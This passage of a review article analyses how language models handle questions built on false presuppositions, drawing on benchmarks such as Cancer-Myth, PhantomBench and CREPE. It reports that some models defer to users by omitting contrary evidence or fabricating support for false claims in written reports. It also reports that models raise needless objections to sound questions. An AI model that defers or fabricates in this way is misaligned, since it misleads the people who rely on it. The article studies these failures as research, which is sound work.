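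For each unsound question, they should separately ask the equivalent of (b), "Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize?", and keep only the unsound questions for which the model correctly answers no. Otherwise, high confidence in a false answer might just mean that the model hasn't learned the facts.

They would also have to measure confidence in a direct answer. A good model will often reply to (a) with "She won only two", and its high confidence in that reply doesn't show how confident it would be in a date. Refusals cause the same problem. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a trained "I don't know" can look just as confident as a correct answer. The researchers could have the model complete "She won it in…", then measure the token probabilities, P(True) and the agreement between repeated attempts.

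Finally, they would train a probe on some types of question and test it on others. This requires access to activations, which developers have for their own models and outsiders have for open-weight ones. If confidence separated the two groups as well as the probe did, and combining them didn't help, one signal would be enough and Wagner's result would be a limitation of small models. If the probe succeeded where every measure of confidence failed, the signals would be separate in frontier models too. If both the probe and confidence failed on presuppositions that the model rejects when asked directly, the most likely explanation would be that the model doesn't use that knowledge when it answers the question. People make a similar mistake when they know the ark was Noah's but still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it.

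## How often do current models challenge false presuppositions?

How often models challenge false presuppositions depends heavily on the questions. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025), GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, rejected 84% of the false presuppositions about German politics. But in *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it fully corrected only 6% of the false presuppositions about cancer. The political questions described rather unlikely events, while the cancer questions were ones that a leading model had already failed.

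The newest models in both tests date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5 corrected 42% of the cancer questions, so later models may well do better still.

### Party leaders at the wrong conference

Sieker and colleagues tested whether the linguistic form of a presupposition affects how models respond. They wrote 1,104 questions in German, each of which falsely presupposes that a party leader was at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the right-wing AfD resented that its leader Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama 3 8B answered yes and said that some AfD members had criticised the course as cooperation with a party they reject.

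The questions combine 23 presupposition triggers, three sentence forms, likely and unlikely activities, and eight pairings of parties. Each model answered every question three times, and human annotators sorted the replies:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected the presupposition | 84.1% | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Accepted it | 10.0% | 50.0% | 91.5% |
| Gave an imprecise answer | 6.0% | 34.4% | 6.1% |

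(The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but according to its tables that is roughly how often Llama accepted the presupposition.)

GPT-4o rejected 83% to 85% of the presuppositions whether the question was plain, negated or contained a word such as "possibly". The rate should stay steady, because negating a question or adding such a word doesn't remove its presupposition. Llama rejected 21% in plain questions but only 9% in those with "possibly" and similar words.

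The type of trigger had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o's rejection rate ranged from 74% for possessives to 90% for change-of-state verbs such as "stop". The low rate for possessives came mostly from imprecise answers. GPT-4o accepted more falsehoods after verbs like "resent", which take a fact for granted.

Plausibility mattered much more than grammar. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the presuppositions about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but 74% of those about likely ones, such as giving a speech. It also did better when the parties were far apart politically, rejecting 91% for the Left party and the AfD, compared with 70% for the Left and the centre-left SPD. People show a similar pattern in the Moses illusion. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often don't notice that it should be Noah, but they do notice the error if the name is Nixon.

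This raises a doubt about what the 84% measures. Asked about the applause after Lars Klingbeil's speech at the CDU conference, GPT-4o answered that he had given no such speech, on the grounds that leading politicians rarely speak at a rival's conference. That is a good reason to doubt that the speech happened, but a weak reason to deny it outright. Every presupposition in the test is false, so a model that rejects whatever sounds odd would score well. The same model would wrongly correct a user who asked about a surprising event that really happened.

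### Questions from cancer patients

Zhu and colleagues began with 25 real questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation. Three cancer physicians rated replies from three language models and from licensed social workers, without knowing the source of each reply. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5 and the social workers 3.20. But the physicians noticed that the models often did not correct patients' mistaken beliefs.

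In one example, a person asked what to expect after their 70-year-old mother, who had advanced lymphoma, was told by her companions that she would get no treatment because of the stage. The model helpfully answered the question as worded by describing palliative care and hospices. It didn't mention that even advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable, so the family might never ask a doctor about treatment.

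To study the problem on a larger scale, the researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and had language models write patients' questions that assumed the myths were true. A model then answered each question, another judged the answer, and the researchers kept the questions whose false presupposition the answering model had failed to recognise. Physicians reviewed 888 of these and accepted 585, after checking that each contained a false presupposition and came with a medically sound correction.

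They then tested 17 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are some of the results:

| Model | False presuppositions fully corrected |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% |

A reply that showed some awareness of the mistake but didn't clearly correct it does not count towards these percentages.

The results don't show how often models fail real patients, because the researchers built the question set from the failures of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About half of the candidate questions came from the run that targeted GPT-4o, so its score of 5.8% is partly a result of how the questions were selected. The scores of the three newer models are more informative because the questions weren't chosen to defeat them, although questions that fool one model often fool its successor too.

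All the models did badly when patients believed that no treatment existed or that a side effect was inevitable. For example, one question asks for advice on the social life of an uncle with colorectal cancer who thinks he will have to wear a colostomy bag forever. A model can give good advice about living with a permanent colostomy without correcting his false belief that he will need one.

Telling models to watch for false presuppositions improved their accuracy on questions that contained them but reduced it on other questions. With a cautionary instruction written using GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the cancer questions rose from 41% to 88%. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 68% on 150 questions that physicians had judged free of false presuppositions, and by 4 to 10 percentage points on each of five standard medical tests. The project page,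 *Cancer-Myth* (2026), gives the same figures for the two sets of cancer questions, but the paper's abstract reports a gain to 80% and a false-alarm rate of 41%.

Those 150 questions were also an unusually hard sample, because models had wrongly flagged them as containing false presuppositions. The instruction would probably cause fewer false alarms on ordinary questions from patients.

### Things that do not exist

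Question (b) asks whether Curie won a third Nobel Prize, and (a) asks when she won it. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) made the same comparison with more than 62,000 invented terms and names. A program recombined pieces of real ones into items such as "levamisole dermatitis", "Battle for Wagner" and "Dock Hill miners' strike". The researchers then discarded anything that appeared in a collection of over 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, books and academic papers.

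For each item, they asked whether it existed, what it meant, when it began or happened, and where. A reply counted as a hallucination if it answered the question without abstaining. The table shows how often six of the 21 models did this for about 1,000 invented events, works and places:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
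| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost never said that an invented thing or event existed, but it usually named a place when asked where it was or had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little difference between these two kinds of question. With invented technical terms, however, it confirmed their existence only 3% of the time but explained their meaning 35% of the time.

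Llama 3.1 8B seems the best of the six, but it also abstained more often than many models on questions about real things. Its low rates may come more from general caution than from skill at recognising invented things.

Larger models did not always do better. Qwen 3 models generally improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest, with 32 billion, did worse. When asked where invented things were, it made up an answer 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Specialist training also had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma hallucinated about invented medical terms far less than the general version, but medical and legal versions of Mistral did worse than the original.

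The scoring accepts some replies that would leave a user misinformed. A model may say that an invented strike has no recorded date, which counts as abstaining but implies that the strike took place. Jung and Gonen also read 64 abstentions closely and found that 17% contained false or invented information about something else.

The test's definition of non-existence is also a problem, because it relies on the closed-world assumption. A local strike could easily have happened without that exact phrase appearing in the collection. Jung and Gonen acknowledge this and note that the collection ends in 2023.

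They also observed that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly, probably because the search finds nothing. This resembles Kaplan's empty query, with the web as the database. But an empty search is weaker evidence that something doesn't exist if the thing would be rare or the language has fewer web pages. Without search, models treated rare real things much like invented ones. Across models and types of question, abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.76 with those for rare things, but only 0.32 with those for common ones.

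### When the user asks for supporting evidence

People can take a falsehood for granted with more or less insistence. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested this with about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They worded each claim in five ways. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the wordings ran as follows:

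1. A neutral question asks whether the claim is true.
2. A mild version says that the claim has come to the user's attention and asks for more about it.
3. A stronger version calls the claim widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
4. A writing request mentions credible sources and asks for help with an article confirming the claim.
5. A writing demand orders a comprehensive report confirming it.

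The researchers tested six models in December 2025 and January 2026, each with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, and again with more reasoning. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. For a false claim, only disagreement counted as right. These are the percentages of false claims that three of the models disagreed with, with little or no reasoning first and more reasoning second:

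| Wording | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 83 / 84 | 79 / 79 | 73 / 79 |
| Mild | 78 / 79 | 68 / 71 | 59 / 69 |
| Stronger | 75 / 76 | 63 / 67 | 48 / 63 |
| Writing request | 62 / 70 | 51 / 61 | 30 / 50 |
| Writing demand | 45 / 59 | 54 / 63 | 16 / 30 |

The six models with reasoning failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims, averaged over the five wordings. For writing demands, the range was 37% to 70%.

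Stronger wording also made models agree more with *true* claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning agreed with 80% of them after neutral questions and 91% after writing demands. So stronger wording seems to make models more likely to agree whether or not a claim is true.

Some of the later wordings go beyond presupposition in the strict sense. "It is widely accepted that…" states the claim openly, and a request for a report is a writing task, which a model may treat like arguing one side of a debate. The steep fall at the bottom of the table probably reflects models following instructions as well as accepting a false premise. But the user never says that the report is an exercise, and it would mislead someone who wants to know about the Sphinx.

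Reasoning helped most where the wording was most insistent. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by one percentage point on neutral questions and by almost 14 on writing demands. GPT-5 Mini gained nothing on neutral questions and nine points on demands. This suggests that reasoning gave these models few new facts and mainly made them more likely to use those they had. The pattern didn't hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained slightly more on neutral questions than on demands and got worse on writing requests.

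### Does reasoning help or hurt?

Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points across all claims, true and false. Kirichenko and colleagues had found in AbstentionBench that training models to reason made them abstain 24% less on average. Both results can be right because different replies earn credit on the two tests.

AbstentionBench averages over six groups of questions, and only four of its sources contain questions with false premises. The other groups include questions that are subjective, lack context or involve outdated information, and a model should often say that it can't answer them.

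The treatment of neutral replies also differs. Imagine that a model responds to 100 false claims, with these invented results:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 50 | 60 |
| Stays neutral | 25 | 5 |
| Agrees | 25 | 35 |

Sathyanathan and colleagues would count only the disagreements, so the score would rise from 50% to 60%. AbstentionBench also counts expressions of uncertainty, so its score would fall from 75% to 65% if all the neutral replies expressed uncertainty. The model has become more decisive, which makes it both right and wrong more often.

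Sathyanathan and colleagues found that reasoning made models take sides more often. Some of the health claims they tested were partly true, and the right reply to these was neutral. Reasoning lowered accuracy on such claims in four of the six models, including GPT-OSS, where accuracy fell from 26% to 8%. This is similar to the AbstentionBench result, on a smaller scale.

The choice of models may also account for some of the difference. The 24% figure comes from two pairs of open models, each consisting of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was trained from. Average abstention fell from 66% to 46% in one pair and from 71% to 43% in the other, an average drop of 24 percentage points. These two training methods may have reduced abstention unusually sharply. OpenAI's o1, a commercial reasoning model, abstained in 66% of cases where it should have, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and did better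 than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets.

The evidence from Sathyanathan and colleagues is stronger for false presuppositions, because they compared each model with itself and checked whether the reply rejected the claim. Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models hallucinated more about invented things, but they compared different models with each other. When they gave GPT-OSS a larger allowance for reasoning, it hallucinated less but ran out of space more often before finishing a reply.

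The two benchmarks that varied model size agree more closely. In AbstentionBench, Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions with 8 billion parameters and on 68% with 405 billion. The smallest version abstained on 79% of questions whose answer was unknown to everyone, but on only 53% of questions with a false premise.

### Falsehoods that take two steps to find

The question "Which Nobel Prize did Marie Curie win in the year that Ernest Rutherford won his?" has a false presupposition that is easy to miss. To notice it, one has to recall that Rutherford won in 1908 and then that Curie won nothing that year. In *MultiHoax*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) collected 700 questions of this kind, covering seven countries and ten subjects. They considered earlier tests too easy, since recent models have little trouble with questions such as what colour human wings are.

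One of their questions asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's freestyle 125 kg gold at the first Olympics where the archer Zahra Nemati carried the flag. Those were the 2016 games in Rio, where no Iranian won that event. The options include Hassan Yazdani, who won gold there at 74 kg, two other real wrestlers, and "I do not know".

All six models tested on MultiHoax struggled, across countries, subjects and types of reasoning. But the format makes both failures and successes hard to interpret. The correct option is always "I do not know", so a model that knows nothing about wrestling can score full marks by admitting it. Even a model that knows who won every medal cannot say that no Iranian won the medal in question, and must either name somebody or claim ignorance. MultiHoax therefore measures willingness to decline, and a high score would not show that a model could correct the person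 asking.

### Three reasons for a missing correction

A model that answers (a) with "1921" may not know how many Nobel Prizes Curie won. It may know that she won two, and would say so if asked (b), but fail to use this when asked for a date. Or it may recognise while working on the answer that there was no third prize, and give a date anyway because the user seems to want one.

Asking about a claim neutrally helps to identify whether a model lacks the knowledge to reject it. In the test by Sathyanathan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning failed to reject 16% of false claims when asked neutrally, and 41% when the user demanded a report. Missing knowledge is therefore a poor explanation for its failures on at least 25% of the claims, which it rejected when asked neutrally but not when told to confirm them.

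By the same subtraction, GPT-OSS said where about three-quarters of PhantomBench's invented events, works and places were, even though it did not affirm that they existed. However, a model can get existence questions right by saying "no" to every unfamiliar name, including real ones, in which case its answers would reveal little about what it knew. Jung and Gonen therefore checked some models on real things, but not GPT-OSS.

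A cautionary prompt more than doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Zhu and colleagues' cancer questions. The prompt contained general advice rather than a list of corrections, and full marks required accurate medical information, so the model must already have had the relevant facts for many of the questions it had failed. This evidence is indirect because Zhu and colleagues didn't ask neutral versions of the questions.

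It is harder to tell whether a model overlooks a falsehood or notices it and defers to the user. The cautionary prompt could have worked either by making Gemini check the premise or by making it defer less to the user. Sathyanathan and colleagues looked for signs of deference in the written reasoning behind 240 replies in which GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 32B supported false claims. The reasoning expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. In 43%, the model selected supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it made up evidence, almost always in response to writing requests or demands.

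In these tests, the clearest sign of deference is when a model's reasoning includes contrary evidence that its final answer leaves out. Expressed doubt is weaker evidence, because a model can be unsure about a claim without having recognised that it is false. Kirichenko and colleagues also found doubts in models' reasoning that were missing from the final answers, but they warn that written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

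The tests compare as follows:

| Test | Evidence that the model had the fact | Evidence that it noticed the falsehood and deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Sathyanathan and colleagues | Neutral questions | Written reasoning, for two models |
| Jung and Gonen | Questions about existence | None |
| Zhu and colleagues | Improvement after a cautionary prompt | None |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | None | Doubts in written reasoning |
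| Sieker and colleagues | None | None |
| Shafiei and colleagues | None | None |

A cleaner test of deference would keep the false presupposition fixed and change only what the user appears to want. One version of (a) could add "I just need the year", another "Tell me if I've got anything wrong", and a third a neutral reminder to check the facts. The test would include only models that answer (b) correctly. If the invitation to object produced many more corrections than the reminder, deference would be the likelier cause of the missed corrections. If the reminder produced just as many, the model had probably failed to check.

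The remedies differ too. A web search can supply a fact the model lacks, and asking (b) before (a) can get the model to use a fact it knows but neglected. Neither would help much when the model already has "Curie won only two" in its reasoning but leaves it out of the reply.

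## Does checking every presupposition do more good than harm?

An assistant could check everything a question takes for granted before answering it. Even an error-prone check may be worthwhile if one question in four contains a false presupposition. But if only one in twenty does, almost all the questions checked will have nothing wrong with them, and the false alarms may outweigh the successes.

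### How many questions contain one?

The usual figure for the share of questions with false presuppositions is 25%, from *CREPE*, which found them in 751 of its 3,004 test questions. The questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators read each question with its most upvoted comment and judged whether the comment pointed out a false presupposition. If it did, they wrote down the presupposition and a correction. Two people labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements.

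Few of these questions are as clear-cut as question (a), about the date of Curie's third Nobel Prize. In a sample of 50, only 6% assumed that something exists when it doesn't. More often the question misdescribed how something works, as in "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", when power plants don't store current. Another question asked how insects survive the winter when they have such short lives, and it was counted as having a false presupposition because some insects live longer. The first two annotators agreed on only 75% of questions. Another team that used the same forum found false presuppositions in 10% of questions, because it ignored comments that reject only part of what a question assumes.

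*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) studied Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches paired with Wikipedia pages. It estimates that unsupported presuppositions explain 21% of the cases where the page couldn't answer the search. About half of the dataset is unanswerable in this sense, so the share of all searches is nearer 11%. The paper also counts a presupposition as unsupported if that one page doesn't back it up, whether or not it is true. *CREPE*, using its own definition, puts false presuppositions at under 5% of Natural Questions, though it notes that the dataset's makers had filtered their questions heavily.

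Because neither figure describes what people ask chatbots, Wang and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. One of the researchers went through randomly chosen messages that ended in a question mark until they had 100 usable questions. About 13 of these had a false presupposition.

This estimate is the most relevant but also the least reliable. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 8% to 21%. When a second person labelled the same 100 questions, the two labellers disagreed about 15 of them, which is more than the number of false presuppositions they were counting. The researchers also discarded questions they couldn't judge without specialist knowledge, which may well contain more mistakes than average.

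### Extract, then check

In January 2021, Bing answered the question "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" with "1896". (Martin Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789. In 1896, Becquerel found that it gives off radiation.) Kim and colleagues used this example to argue for a procedure with three steps, which would treat (a) as follows:

1. Extract the presuppositions. Question (a) takes for granted that Curie won a third Nobel Prize, and therefore also a first and a second.
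2. Check each one against a source. A list of laureates confirms the first and second prizes but not the third.
3. Write the reply. If every presupposition passes, answer the question. If one fails, say which.

Their own program extracted presuppositions with grammatical templates, and 134 of the 162 it produced were valid. The errors included inferring from "bachelor's degree" that a bachelor has a degree. Checking whether presuppositions were true was harder, and their best checker was right 79% of the time, compared with 78% for always giving the more common verdict.

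Language models can now do all three steps from written instructions, and there is good reason to think the procedure helps them, because it turns (a) into (b), "Did Marie Curie win a third Nobel Prize?", and models are often better at (b). *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* tested a small model, Minerva-7B, on the same 25 falsehoods worded in five ways. The model got 18 wrong when the prompt presupposed the falsehood, and between one and four wrong with each of the other four wordings.

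### What happens to ordinary questions

Most research on these methods has measured only how well they deal with false presuppositions. Wang and colleagues also measured what the methods do to ordinary questions, meaning those whose presuppositions are true. They used four benchmarks that contain both kinds:

- *CREPE*, with its questions from Reddit
- (QA)², a set of real search-engine queries
- Syn-QA², which pairs sound questions with unsound ones by swapping names in facts from a database (for example, "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?")
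- Cancer-Myth, the questions about cancer that Zhu and colleagues had language models write and physicians check

They compared answering directly with several versions of extracting and checking presuppositions, with telling the model to look for false assumptions, and with prompts tuned automatically for the task. They also switched off parts of a model and trained one model further. The models were Gemini 3 Flash and four open models with roughly 8 billion parameters each. Some had no documents to consult, others had a few passages or many, and Gemini could also search the web.

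Gemini also judged the replies, scoring each from 1 to 5. For a false-presupposition question, a reply scored 1 if it ignored or reinforced the mistake and 5 if it clearly corrected the mistake and explained why. For an ordinary question, a reply scored 1 if it wrongly objected to something in the question and 5 if it answered directly.

In almost every setting, the methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on ordinary questions. These are Gemini's average scores on the cancer questions when it had no documents, worked out from the paper's full results:

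| Method | False-presupposition questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 |
| Extract and check | 3.30 | 3.87 |
| PreWoMe (extract, then comment on the question before answering) | 4.52 | 3.64 |
| Ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 4.70 | 1.21 |
| Prompt tuned only on false presuppositions | 4.90 | 2.56 |

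Asking Gemini whether a question contained a false assumption made it catch nearly all the false assumptions, but it also objected to 95 of the 100 ordinary questions.

Further training produced a more extreme result. One version of Qwen2.5 7B was trained on false-presupposition questions about cancer and ordinary questions from a different dataset that wasn't about cancer. Afterwards it objected to every ordinary cancer question in the test, probably because it had learned that questions about cancer contain mistakes.

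When scoring answers to ordinary questions, the judge looked only for needless objections, so a confident wrong answer could score 5. The scores therefore don't measure whether checking presuppositions made answers more or less accurate.

### The break-even point

Wang and colleagues combine the two scores according to how common each kind of question is. If *P* is the share of questions with a false presupposition, *V<sub>F</sub>* is the average score on those and *V<sub>T</sub>* the average score on the rest, the overall score is

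*P* × *V<sub>F</sub>* + (1 − *P*) × *V<sub>T</sub>*

Suppose a method raises *V<sub>F</sub>* by a gain *G* and lowers *V<sub>T</sub>* by a loss *L*. The overall score improves only if *P* × *G* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *L*, which means that

*G*/*L* > (1 − *P*)/*P*

With their estimate of 13%, the right-hand side is 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, so a method has to gain at least 6.7 points on false-presupposition questions for every point it loses on ordinary ones. The required gain is 11.5 points if the true share is 8%, 3.8 if it is 21%, and 3 if it is 25%. At 50%, gains and losses count equally.

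Here are the overall scores for the same methods on the cancer questions:

| Method | *P* = 13% | *P* = 25% | *P* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 4.63 | 4.30 | 3.60 |
| Prompt tuned on both kinds of question | 4.65 | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| Extract and check | 3.80 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| PreWoMe | 3.75 | 3.86 | 4.08 |
| Ask whether the question contains a false assumption | 1.66 | 2.08 | 2.96 |
| Prompt tuned only on false presuppositions | 2.86 | 3.15 | 3.73 |

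PreWoMe would rank first on a benchmark in which half the questions are unsound. When 13% are unsound, it does much worse than answering directly, which Wang and colleagues conclude is the best method overall. Simply extracting and checking presuppositions matches answering directly only when about half the questions are unsound.

The prompt tuned on both kinds of question is the only serious alternative to answering directly. It is very slightly ahead at 13% in this table, and level with direct answers when the results with documents and web search are averaged in. On Reddit questions, though, the same approach gained 0.44 points on unsound questions and lost 0.40 on sound ones, so it would help overall only if nearly half of the questions were unsound. There was also less room for improvement on Reddit questions, because Gemini got full marks on 70% of those with false presuppositions when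 it answered directly.

### Why medicine and law may differ

Wang and colleagues expect false presuppositions to be more common in medicine and law, where people ask about things they haven't studied. *What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and Wong, 2026) found incorrect assumptions in a considerable portion of the questions it collected. But the share may not reach 25%, let alone 50%. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) searched 33,090 Reddit posts that clinicians had answered, looking for cases where the clinician addressed a mistaken assumption instead of answering the patient's question. They kept 1,103, or about 3%. The true share must be higher, since clinicians will let small mistakes pass and the researchers dropped cases that lacked context.

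The stakes are a better reason to treat medicine differently. In one of Sambara and colleagues' examples, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to take out a splinter. She needs to see a doctor urgently. Wang's weighted score penalizes a missed correction here no more than a needless objection to a question about sport.

If a missed correction is *c* times as bad as a needless objection, the required ratio falls to (1 − *P*)/(*c* × *P*). With *c* = 5 and *P* = 13%, it is about 1.3. PreWoMe would then be worth using, because it gained 1.7 points on the cancer questions for each point it lost. Extracting and checking still wouldn't be worth using, because it gained slightly less than it lost.

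Needless objections can do harm in medicine too, for instance if an assistant tells a patient that the treatment her oncologist recommended is a myth. Sambara and colleagues acknowledge that doubting what patients report can undermine their trust. Their test can't measure this harm, because it contains only questions that needed redirecting.

Legal questions add another difficulty because whether a presupposition is true can depend on location. "How long do I have to return a car I bought from a dealer?" presupposes a right that only some buyers have. However good its sources are, a checker can't determine whether the buyer has that right unless it is told where they live.

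### "Not found" is not "false"

Kaplan's CO-OP searched records that were supposed to be complete, so it could treat an empty result as evidence that a course didn't exist. An empty result from Wikipedia or the web shows only that the system found no support for the presupposition.

That happens often, even when the presupposition is true. *CREPE* observes that confirming a true presupposition usually takes far more searching than spotting a false one, since few writers spell out what everyone takes for granted. But Kim and colleagues point out that writers rarely state negative facts either. They give the example of the search "what is the stock symbol for mars candy". Mars is privately owned and has no stock symbol, but an article about the company may never mention this. A search may therefore find no evidence whether the presupposition is true or false, and a checker that treats missing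 evidence as a sign of falsehood will reject most true presuppositions along with most false ones.

Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they tested the checking step by itself. They skipped the extraction and gave each checker a prepared list of presuppositions. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Benchmark and source | False presuppositions rejected | True presuppositions accepted |
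|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, no documents | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer-Myth, web search | 96% | 31% |
| Syn-QA², no documents | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA², web search | 94% | 76% |

None of the open models accepted even half of the true presuppositions on either benchmark. MiniCheck, a program that judges whether a document supports a claim, accepted only about one in nine of the true ones about cancer. "Not supported" is a reasonable verdict for it to give, but the procedure then treats that verdict as "false". The language models could not make this distinction because their instructions allowed only "true" and "false". Kim and colleagues were more careful in 2021 and had their system say it "could not verify" a presupposition, since the single page it had read might have left something out.

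Documents that don't mention a presupposition can't fully explain why models reject true ones, though. Gemini rejected two-thirds of the true cancer presuppositions when it had no documents, and letting it reason first made it reject more. The instruction to check facts may itself make models more likely to reject true presuppositions.

Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. One member of Wang's team wrote out the presuppositions of the ordinary cancer questions, and nobody separately checked that each was true. In one question, an oncologist has strongly recommended that a pregnant woman with breast cancer end the pregnancy. The listed presupposition is that ending a pregnancy is recommended for breast cancer treatment. The checker is given this statement without the rest of the question, and as a general claim it is doubtful, because many women have treatment while pregnant.

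Even with the better results, on Syn-QA² with web search, the checker would raise many needless objections. Given 100 questions with one presupposition each, 13 of them false, it would catch 12 of the 13 but also reject about 21 of the 87 true ones, so nearly two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. Most questions have more than one presupposition, which makes a needless objection more likely. If a question has three true presuppositions, and the checker has an independent 76% chance of accepting each, it will accept all three only 44% of the time.

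The complete procedure did less harm than these figures suggest. Gemini rejected 67% of the true cancer presuppositions on the prepared list, but when it extracted the presuppositions itself, only 32% of the ordinary questions got a score of 1 or 2. It may have extracted statements that were easier to confirm, or ignored some of the checker's verdicts when it wrote the reply. Wang and colleagues are probably right that checking is the weakest step, but testing that step alone overstates the harm to users.

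The Curie questions show why a third verdict would help. Suppose the checker uses a short biography that mentions two Nobel Prizes but no letters. It finds no support for "Curie won a third Nobel Prize", which (a) presupposes, or for "Curie wrote letters in 1903", which (c) presupposes on its natural reading. The first claim is false, as the Nobel Prize organisation's complete list of laureates would prove, but the second is almost certainly true. An assistant that treated both as false would be right to correct the person who asked (a) but would mislead the person who asked (c).

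### Could better checking remove the trade-off?

A gain on one kind of question need not cause a loss on the other, because a perfect checker would accept every true presupposition and reject every false one. Defenders of the method can therefore argue that Wang and colleagues tested weak checkers, and that better retrieval would fix them.

The evidence on retrieval is mixed. When the open models received the four most relevant passages for each Syn-QA² question, Llama 3 8B went from accepting 23% of true presuppositions to 44%, and Gemma from 9% to 43%. With every available passage, Llama accepted 13%. Compared with no documents, web search raised Gemini's score by only two points on Syn-QA² and lowered it by two on the cancer questions. Sambara and colleagues gave five models passages from a medical retrieval system, and all five then addressed fewer of the patients' false assumptions,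 with GPT-5 dropping from 88% to 75%. But the passages also made the models less likely to give the advice the patient had mistakenly asked for.

A system could instead check only the questions that look suspicious. Wagner's probe identifies these from a model's internal activations. The conversation's history may also help, since Xiong and colleagues found that whether a question is incorrect depends heavily on how incorrect the questions before it were. Someone who has just asked about Curie's third prize may be more likely than most to make a related mistake in the next question.

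The system could also object only when it finds evidence *against* a presupposition, not when it simply finds no evidence for it. This would avoid objections to most sound questions. It would also miss falsehoods that nobody has explicitly denied, such as that Mars has a stock symbol, unless the system knew of a list complete enough to rule them out.

To show that a method removes the trade-off, researchers would have to find that it raises the score on false-presupposition questions while leaving the score on ordinary questions almost unchanged. A higher score on ordinary questions isn't enough. When Gemini could search the web before deciding whether a cancer question contained a false assumption, its score on ordinary questions rose from 1.21 to 4.96, but its score on false-presupposition questions fell from 4.70 to 2.14, no better than when it answered directly. The method had only become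 less ready to object. Researchers should therefore vary how readily each method objects, and compare how many false presuppositions the methods catch at the same rate of needless objections.

They would also need many more ordinary questions. If 13% of questions have false presuppositions and a method gains a full point on those, its average score on the rest can fall by only 0.15 points before the gain is cancelled. On a test with 100 ordinary questions, the number Wang and colleagues had for cancer, one needless objection that turns a 5 into a 1 lowers that average by 0.04 points. The method would still beat direct answers after three such objections, but not after four.

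## Which response serves the person asking?

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen chose their own standard for a good reply and had a language model apply it, whereas Kim and colleagues asked people which replies they preferred. Kim's team collected four replies to each of 100 search questions with failed presuppositions. Five raters, recruited on an internal Google platform, compared all six pairs of replies to each question, making 3,000 judgements in total.

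One question was where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. These were the four kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | What it told the person |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The question is unanswerable. |
| Failed presupposition | The question is unanswerable because the system could not verify that anybody sells these squirrels. |
| Related sentence | The question is unanswerable because the squirrel grows to 20 cm and can glide. |
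| Answer from a search system | The owner of a gnome had decided not to sell it on eBay again. |

The raters preferred the reply that named the failed presupposition to each of the other three, and especially clearly to the bare refusal. The pointless remark about gliding was included to check that people didn't simply like longer replies.

This is reasonable evidence that people want to know why a question has no answer. But the other replies were weak, and none of the four corrected the mistake and then offered something useful, such as a similar animal that people do keep as a pet. The raters also only imagined typing the question, so they may not have held the false belief themselves. And because every question had a failed presupposition, the study didn't test how people react when an assistant wrongly objects to a sound one.

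### Changing people's minds

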